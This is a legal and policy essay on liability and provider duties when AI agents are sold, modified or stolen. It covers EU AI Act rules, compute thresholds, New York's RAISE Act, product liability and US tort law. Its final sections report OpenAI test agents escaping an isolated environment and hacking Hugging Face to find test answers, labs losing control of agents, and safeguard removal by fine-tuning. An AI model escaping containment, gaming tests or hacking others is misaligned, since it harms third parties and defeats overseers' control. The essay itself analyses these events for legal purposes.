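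The first provider can exclude itself from this provision by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, the exclusion disapplies the whole provision, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its old role. A provider that gave this warning would then be worse off than one that didn't. The rest of the exclusion's wording shows that the drafters meant to remove only the duty to cooperate.

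So a one-line restriction in the shop's terms of sale could leave the recruiter with all of a provider's duties but without the shop's documents. This is reasonable when a stranger repurposes a system against the developer's wishes. It seems much less reasonable when the seller knows that its customer is a recruitment firm and what the firm plans to do. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't specify where such a restriction must appear, or whether the first provider must support it with technical safeguards.

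A separate paragraph may still impose the duty. It requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the help they will give, and it has no equivalent exclusion. CERRE considers it unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk uses could still owe help under it. The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so on its face even the developer of the shop's open-weight model should have a written agreement with the recruiter.

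The first provider may not learn that its role has ended. CERRE finds no direct duty on a modifier to notify the original provider. In the running example, the two companies signed a contract, so the shop knows who has the agent. But a developer whose system reaches thousands of customers through an online interface may not know that one of them has started using it to screen applicants.

### When the rules apply

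The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Systems in service before the relevant date mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A recruiter that repurposes its agent in 2026 could therefore keep using it for years without a conformity assessment, although employment and data protection law would still apply.

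Companies also need to know how the Commission will interpret the triggers. By June 2026 it had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but according to CERRE, its AI Office was still preparing guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification.

### When an update makes somebody a provider

A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Product liability law separately uses the same phrase to help decide who pays for harm.

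CERRE applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The vendor had not validated the system for any of these changes, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

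Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unaltered system for all its vacancies, including senior ones. It might retrain the model every year on the latest applications, which could slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. It might use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of these cases.

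A change isn't a substantial modification if the vendor foresaw it in its first assessment. The Act makes a similar allowance for systems that keep learning in use, as long as they stay within limits the provider set in advance. Assessing a product for every kind of vacancy takes the vendor more work at the start than a narrow assessment, but it makes customers less likely to become providers by accident.

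CERRE wants to exempt routine updates from the modification rule because companies might otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. It acknowledges that many small updates could together produce a very different system, even if none counts as substantial on its own. It suggests periodic checks of their combined effect as a possible safeguard. Such checks would suit long-running agents, whose operators often adjust instructions and tools gradually, but would add to the operators' costs.

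### Agents that drift into a high-risk use

All three triggers assume that somebody decides to do something. CERRE describes two situations in which nobody clearly does.

In one example, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some begin asking it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, though they still rank the candidates themselves. No manager decided to deploy a recruitment system, and it is unclear whether the company has become the provider of one. A low threshold for becoming a provider would cover many ordinary employers without their realising it, while a high one would let an employer avoid the rules by having a chatbot do most of the sorting and leaving the final list to a person.

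In the other case, the assistant is an agent that can plan and use tools across the company's systems, and it might start contributing to a high-risk purpose that no one deployed it for. Suppose the shop had kept its agent and connected it to the general mailbox, which receives job applications as well as questions about parcels. The agent, told to clear the backlog, begins filtering the applications by answering the promising applicants and filing away the others.

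CERRE argues that the change-of-purpose rule is badly suited to this kind of case, and the Act's definition of intended purpose supports the argument. The Act defines it as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The shop's documents still describe a customer-service agent. On a strict reading, nobody has modified the purpose, so the applicants have less protection than if the shop had bought a tool for screening them.

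CERRE leaves open how the law should divide responsibility between the company that supplied the agent and the one that runs it. It seems sensible for this to depend on what the shop knows. Once the shop notices what the agent is doing and lets it continue, it has chosen the new use as much as if it had instructed the agent to do it. Only the shop can read the agent's logs and limit its access to the mailbox, so it should probably also be responsible for the weeks before anyone notices, unless the supplier knew that its agents tended to behave this way and didn't warn customers.

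A related difficulty is that updating one system can affect others connected to it. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is harmless by itself, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. A recruiter that chains several agents together could similarly have trouble finding the change that made its rankings worse.

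### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Article 25 concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as the shop's agent. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many systems. Since August 2025, these rules have required providers to publish a summary of their training data, among other things. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The shop had the last three roles at once.

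Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify who must comply after somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier counts as a provider if its training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

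A standard approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token of training text, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

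Suppose the shop fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of customer chats, which would be a large collection for a small business. That takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the shop would need 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. If the shop in the example couldn't find or estimate the original figure, the lower threshold would apply. It is 63 times stricter than the threshold based on the actual figure, but the shop would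 still be below it by a factor of about 800.

Anyone who crosses the threshold becomes responsible only for the modification. They can add information about their own training to the original documentation and don't have to reconstruct the model's whole history. CERRE also notes an exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but one of its conditions is that the use doesn't affect people's rights. A recruiter that ranked applicants with its own modified model could hardly meet that condition.

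The recruiter can therefore be the provider of a high-risk system without being the provider of the model inside it. Provider status for the system depends on the system's purpose, regardless of the amount of training, while provider status for the model depends mostly on the amount of training and little on purpose.

### Is computing power the right measure?

The Commission has a practical reason for setting a high threshold. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, students and small firms would have to produce compliance documents for huge numbers of models that hardly anyone uses, and regulators would have to read them. A ratio of computing power is also fairly easy to calculate before training begins, whereas a company may not know how capable or dangerous a modified model is until it has tested it.

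The objection to the one-third test is that risk doesn't closely follow computing power. TamperBench used 64 harmful examples on a 70-billion-parameter model. Even if each example had been a thousand tokens long, one pass through them would have taken about 2.7 × 10^16 operations, nearly 80 million times less than the threshold in the worked example. Someone who removes a model's safeguards is therefore very unlikely to become its provider under the test. Someone who trains it on 5 trillion tokens to teach it Portuguese could become one, although the model may be no more dangerous afterwards.

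In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider whether governments should directly regulate downstream developers, who modify existing models. They accept that these developers can increase risk by making a model more capable or weakening its safety features, and that this can defeat rules aimed only at the original developer. But downstream developers are varied, numerous and growing in number, so regulating them directly could be difficult and could discourage useful work. Governments could instead require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting what customers may change, or rely on gentler tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified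 where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Restrictions by the original developer work best for closed models, because a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data and refuse a job. They are much less effective once the weights are public. The case for placing duties directly on modifiers is therefore clearest for open-weight models, but those duties are also hardest to enforce there. A better test than the Commission's might combine a high computing threshold with a narrow rule for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and distributes the result. That rule would not cover the shop, because any weakening of its model's refusals was accidental.

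California's legislature had tried a computing threshold before the Commission did, in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model would have become a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. Opponents objected that no developer could foresee everything strangers might do with an open model. Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous.

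### New York's change of mind about buyers

New York is one of the few places to have considered what should happen when someone buys an advanced model outright. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It applies only to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model above required, so it doesn't cover the shop or the recruiter.

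The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to large developers. According to JD Supra, it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties.

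Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026 that dropped the rule about buyers. It also brought some key definitions closer to those in California's frontier AI law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, using the required amount of computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Someone who only buys a finished model has not trained it and so does not qualify, and a company that fine-tunes one with modest computing power doesn't seem to qualify either.

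The replacement nevertheless contains a section on ownership. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, after any material change to the information in it, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", whichever comes first. The section doesn't specify who files after a transfer.

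### Who must file after a sale?

A large AI company might sell all its rights in a frontier model to a telephone company that has never trained one. The case for making the seller file the statement starts with the wording of the duty, which applies to large frontier developers. The seller is one because it trained the model, and the sale doesn't change that. Only the seller has an earlier statement to renew. The legislature also left out a proposed rule that would have made buyers count as developers.

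There is also a case for requiring the disclosure from the buyer, which now controls the model, because a statement from anyone else would be of limited use to a regulator. In Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which reproduces the enacted section, the penalty clause imposes $1,000 a day on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The passage on shareholders also calls the company filing the statement "such owner", as if the drafters had assumed that the developer and the owner would always be the same. But the penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section places that duty on large frontier developers. The law also never defines a large frontier model.

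The seller's case looks stronger on the text, but under that reading the state might not learn who has the model. The statement must identify the developer, its addresses, its main shareholders and its contacts, but not the buyer, so a seller could renew it correctly without saying who bought the model. If the seller had also stopped developing, deploying and operating frontier models in New York, it would no longer need a current statement, and perhaps nobody would have to file.

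A buyer that has trained its own frontier model and earns enough is already a large frontier developer, so it needs a statement regardless of the purchase. If someone buys the whole AI company, the model's legal owner may stay the same, but the list of shareholders changes, which counts as a material change to the statement. A theft wouldn't require a new statement, because the thief acquires no ownership.

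The same gap affects more serious duties, such as a frontier developer's duty to report a critical safety incident involving one of "its" models within 72 hours. After a sale, the buyer would probably be the first to know about an incident, but it may not be a frontier developer. The seller is one, but it can argue that the model is no longer its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's statement on signing the 2025 version, which addressed a milder form of this problem. Under that statement, a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. The reporting section of the 2026 text has no such provision, though it lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

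The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, within the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, an early and narrow version of the registries that researchers have proposed for AI agents. Because the office can make rules and decide what the statement must contain, it could require the seller of a frontier model to name the buyer, which would close part of the gap without new legislation. Requiring safety incident reports from a buyer that has never trained a model would probably take an amendment.

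## Who pays for harm after a sale, theft or modification?

If a regulator fines the recruiter for skipping a conformity assessment, the rejected applicant doesn't receive the money and has to bring a claim to get compensation. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, that claim would probably fail because of the kind of harm. In the United States, people harmed by a transferred agent may have more trouble connecting the harm to somebody who can pay for it.

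### Liability without fault in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

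The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products launched that day, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so the shop was already the manufacturer of its customer-service agent before it considered selling it. If the shop launched the agent before 9 December, that version is still governed by the 1985 law, under which software is less clearly a product.

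Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. Under the directive, the definition of a substantial modification comes from product safety law where that law has one. The AI Act's definition refers to an initial conformity assessment, which the shop's agent never needed, so a court might apply the directive's own test. Under that test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

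The recruiter has clearly changed the agent's purpose. Whether it has also created a new hazard may depend on whether a court counts an unfair ranking as a hazard. The case would be easier to decide if the recruiter had also given the agent access to applicants' file storage, because the agent could then delete their files.

If the change is substantial, the law treats the ranking agent as a new product. The new directive then covers it even if the shop's version is too old to be covered, and the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again.

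The recruiter escapes liability if it can prove that the defect lies in a part of the software its modification did not affect. Suppose the recruiter rewrote only the instructions, and the shop's harness has a bug that sometimes deletes files it is supposed to copy. If the recruiter proves this defence, the injured person would have to claim against the shop. The shop could escape liability only by showing that the bug probably did not exist when the shop put the agent into service, or by proving another of the directive's exemptions.

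If both companies are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The sale contract can divide the cost between the companies, but it can't reduce what they owe the injured person.

### Consent, updates and control

A modification is within the first manufacturer's control if that manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If the sale contract states that the recruiter will turn the agent into a ranking tool, the shop has arguably consented to the change. The shop could then lose the defence that the modification introduced the defect after it had put the agent into service. The recruiter might also argue that it isn't a manufacturer under the modification rule, although it would still become one by presenting the agent under its own name.

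Merely knowing about the recruiter's plans may not count as consent. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of another company's component just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. A court could apply the same reasoning to modifications. An open-weight licence is harder to classify, because it gives everyone permission in advance to make changes that the developer will never hear about.

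A manufacturer also keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. If the shop's developers can still send updates to the recruiter's agent, the shop remains liable for defects those updates introduce. It can also be liable for failing to provide an update that the agent needed to stay safe, unless the recruiter received one and didn't install it. The shop can avoid this liability by giving up its access at the sale. The rule is meant to protect users, but it gives sellers a reason to stop supporting them, which may leave the recruiter with an agent that nobody knows how to repair.

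### Free models and stolen ones

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model on Hugging Face is usually exempt. A business that builds a product around the model takes on liability for the model's defects and could have to pay for the harm they cause, even if it downloaded the model for free.

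The exemption is less certain for a large company. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive doesn't specifically address a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service. Treating that company like a hobbyist would be odd, since the free model helps it make money.

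Theft can release a developer from liability, depending on when it happens. A developer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if it proves that somebody else took the product out of the manufacturing process without the developer's consent. Both exemptions would fit a laboratory that loses the weights of an unreleased model. They fit the shop's case poorly because its agent was already in service when the theft happened.

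If a defective product and a third party's crime together cause damage, the crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A security weakness can be a defect. If a thief used one to take over the shop's agent and delete customers' family photographs, the customers could claim the whole loss from the shop, and the shop would then have to pursue the thief.

### What the directive compensates

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The rules on data are especially narrow.

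| What the recruiter's agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes an applicant's only copy of family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photographs that the applicant can restore free from a backup | Probably not, because there may be no financial loss |
| Deletes a freelance designer's portfolio | No, because the designer uses the files professionally |
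| Reveals an applicant's address to a stranger | Not by itself, though data protection law may provide compensation |
| Ranks an applicant last because of their ethnicity | Not by itself, though equality law may provide compensation |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, if the applicant can prove a defect and the causal link |

So an applicant who loses holiday pictures can claim without proving carelessness, while one who loses a job because of discrimination has to use another law. The directive doesn't affect claims under those other laws. The recruiter is the natural defendant in a discrimination case because it chose to use the ranking, and it doesn't matter much whether it also counts as the agent's manufacturer.

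The directive makes proof easier for the harms it does cover. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. After a sale, though, the shop may have kept the test results. The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so the claimant might need to sue both companies to see all the evidence.

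Some of the directive's rules also help people who don't know whom to sue. The three-year deadline for starting a case doesn't begin until the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, who the liable company is. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, a distributor that sold the product is itself liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A marketplace for second-hand agents would therefore have a good reason to learn who its sellers are. This rule doesn't help if a thief has copied the agent, because nobody distributed that copy.

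### The developer under American law

In the United States, claims for harm usually depend on state law and vary by state. The general claim is negligence, for which the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to take it. A 2024 primer from the research organisation RAND, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, treats negligence liability as a serious legal risk for developers that don't take enough precautions, such as storing a model securely.

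A developer may still be liable for harm done with a stolen model if it carelessly left the model open to theft. A third party's crime can break the chain of causation, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. But it usually doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. For example, a warehouse that promises to guard valuables and leaves the door open can't avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglars.

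Courts have disagreed about whether a vehicle's owner is liable when a thief injures someone with it. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked with the key inside, and somebody took it and ran over a pedestrian. A federal appeals court in Washington held the truck's owner liable. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the key in the ignition was not liable to a motorcyclist injured by the thief.

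A developer with poor security resembles the truck owner, since it knows criminals want its model. But the person who took the truck caused an accident soon afterwards, whereas someone who steals a model might sell copies to several people, one of whom removes its safeguards and uses it for fraud two years later. The longer that chain is, the more easily the developer can argue that the fraud was not a foreseeable result of its poor security. It could also argue that the criminal would have used a freely available model instead, so the theft made no difference.

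The developer of an open-weight model can't claim that the model was stolen. It also can't easily claim that misuse was unforeseeable, now that TamperBench has shown how reliably people can remove safeguards. A court would have to decide whether publishing the model was unreasonable, weighing the risk against the benefits of open release and considering what precautions were available. A developer that had tested how easily people could remove its safeguards would probably be in a better position than one that hadn't, unless the results were alarming and it published anyway.

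Negligence law is of little use to the rejected applicant because it mainly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, and usually doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as missing out on a job. American discrimination law is a better option, and the main federal statute covers employment agencies as well as employers.

### The seller

Negligent entrustment is the closest fit for a claim against the shop. Someone who hands over a dangerous object can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to create an unreasonable risk by using it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

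Courts disagree about whether negligent entrustment covers sales. Some have refused to apply it to sellers, because a seller gives up any right to control the object. Vermont's Supreme Court did apply it to a sale in *Vince v. Wilson* (1989). A woman had given a young relative money for a car although he had no licence and had repeatedly failed his driving test. The court let the injured person pursue claims against the woman, and also against the dealer and salesman, who allegedly knew about his record.

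By that standard, a claim against the shop looks weak. The recruiter is an ordinary business, and nothing suggested that it would use the agent recklessly. The claim would be stronger if the recruiter had asked whether the agent could send thousands of messages without revealing who was behind them. Courts would also have to accept that the doctrine covers software agents, and the traditional rule concerns physical harm.

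A seller can also be liable for failing to disclose a known problem. The shop may know that its agent once sent a customer's bank details to a stranger, which the recruiter can't discover from the software itself. If the shop conceals the incident and the agent leaks details again, the recruiter could have a claim for misrepresentation, and the people whose details leaked might argue that the shop should have given a warning.

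The shop could face more risk if it kept the agent and rented it to the recruiter than if it sold the agent outright and took no part in screening candidates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. The theory was that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made Workday their agent in the legal sense.

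### The buyer and the seller's old debts

The recruiter is responsible for how it uses the agent after the sale. Whether it must also pay for harm the agent did before the sale depends on a different doctrine, successor liability. Suppose the agent had told a customer that a recalled heater was safe, and the heater started a fire. By the time the customer sues, the shop has sold the agent and closed.

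If the recruiter had bought the whole company, the company would still owe the debt. A buyer that acquires only certain assets, such as an agent and its domain, normally leaves the seller's debts behind. American courts recognise four main exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the debts, either expressly or by its conduct.
- The sale was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer is really the old company continuing under another name, often with the same owners.
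- The parties made the sale to escape the seller's creditors.

None of the exceptions applies to the recruiter, which bought an agent from strangers and used it for a different business. The exceptions would matter more if the shop's owner sold the agent to a new company that he also owned, then closed the shop before the customer could sue.

Some states go further. In *Ray v. Alad Corporation* (1977), a man fell from a ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept making the same ladders under the same name. California's Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because it benefited from the old company's reputation and partly because the sale had left the injured man with nobody else to sue.

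This reasoning suits a market in which buyers pay for residual trust. A company that buys a well-known agent and keeps its name, domain and customers gains much the same advantage as the new ladder company did, so it seems fair for it to take on some of the old liabilities too. A buyer that takes only the code and gives it a new name has a better case for not inheriting them. But many states have rejected the *Alad* rule. The rule also concerns defective products, so a court would first have to treat the agent as a product.

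Federal courts also apply a broader version of successor liability to employment discrimination claims. They consider whether the buyer knew about the claim, whether the business continued much as before and whether the seller can still provide a remedy. If the recruiter sold its whole operation after an applicant complained, the buyer could be liable even if it never agreed to take on the liability.

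### When the operator can't pay

A valid claim is worth little against an operator without money. The recruiter might have only a few laptops and a rented office, and a company's shareholders don't normally have to pay its debts. If the recruiter went bankrupt, the applicant would be one creditor among many. An agent that keeps running after its owner disappears presents the same problem, and it can also go on causing harm.

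A company that expects its agent to cause harm could also exploit limited liability by selling the agent cheaply to a shell company with no assets. Courts can undo transfers that owners make to cheat their creditors, but somebody has to discover the scheme and pay for the lawsuit. Bad intentions are also harder to prove when the sale takes place before anyone is harmed.

The injured person may therefore look for a richer defendant, usually the model's developer, but a developer's wealth isn't evidence that it did anything wrong. The developer of the shop's model probably has the most money, though it has the weakest connection to the unfair ranking.

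The EU directive also allows, but doesn't require, member states to use or create compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable, or where the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money, and would cover only the kinds of damage listed in the directive.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known case of harm by AI agents in 2026 is a useful comparison because it involved no transfer. In mid-July, Hugging Face discovered an intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

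OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

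California later alleged that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. So even an operator running its own models with its own monitoring tools could fail to notice what its agents were doing.

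A claimant could cite an earlier alarm to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could reply that moving around its own network is very different from breaking into another company's.

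The alarm is strong evidence because the company that received it also had the power to stop the agents. After a sale, one company may have the warning while another controls the agent. If the shop had received a similar warning and sold its agent without disclosing the warning, it could no longer have acted on what it knew, and the recruiter, who could have intervened, would have had no reason to.

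Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

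California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading people about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. He wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

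Both cases are at an early stage. They are mostly about whether OpenAI was careful and honest enough, and neither is a claim by Hugging Face for its losses. OpenAI has admitted that it ran the agents, so nobody needs to work out who did. If a thief had run the same models from a rented server, Hugging Face might still not know whom to sue.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The breach also revealed a weakness in American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors used against the creators of Mirai, generally applies only when someone gains access intentionally. OpenAI's staff started a test, but there is no suggestion that they meant to attack Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and leave nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent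 blame unclear*).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend that law with an AI Agent Accountability Act. Under the bill, as described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

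The "should have known" standard would matter a great deal for open-weight models. Most developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. The dispute would be over which precautions are reasonable when anyone can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. The bill also doesn't clearly cover a company that sells an agent it neither built nor currently runs. The bill wouldn't help the rejected applicant, whose complaint doesn't involve hacking.

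Hawley promoted the bill at a Senate hearing on 30 September, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction the next day. The bill was still a proposal on 10 October. By then, Representative Lori Trahan had released a draft of a broader bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

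### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, holds that companies are already responsible for their agents. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, explained this position at a Reuters event on 25 September. He compared an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to, and criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed records of who authorised an agent's task and what limits they set.

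Ferguson has been less willing to blame developers for what their customers do. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He argued that the agency was exceeding its powers by punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because other people might use it deceptively. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025, after he became chair.

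These positions suggest that after a transfer the FTC would look first at the new operator. It would have a case against the recruiter if the recruiter misled applicants about how it ranked them, but probably not against the shop or the model's developer. An injured person can't sue under the FTC Act and has to hope the agency acts. At the end of September, the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI testing organisation METR. The investigation reportedly included incidents in which agents left their test environments. No result has been announced.

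The White House also prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm.

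That remains a policy preference, and it doesn't settle who counts as the creator. Bessent's remark fits OpenAI, which built and ran its models, but it is much less helpful for the recruiter's agent, which three parties created in different ways.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the model's developer, the shop and the recruiter.

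They can still blame one another, because AB 316 leaves a defendant free to argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The shop could argue that its agent worked well until the recruiter changed the instructions, and the recruiter could reply that the model was already biased when it arrived. For a transferred agent, those arguments are likely to matter more than the defense California has banned.

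### Is existing law enough?

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch holds that existing liability law can deal with AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly supported this view at the Senate hearing. He said the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

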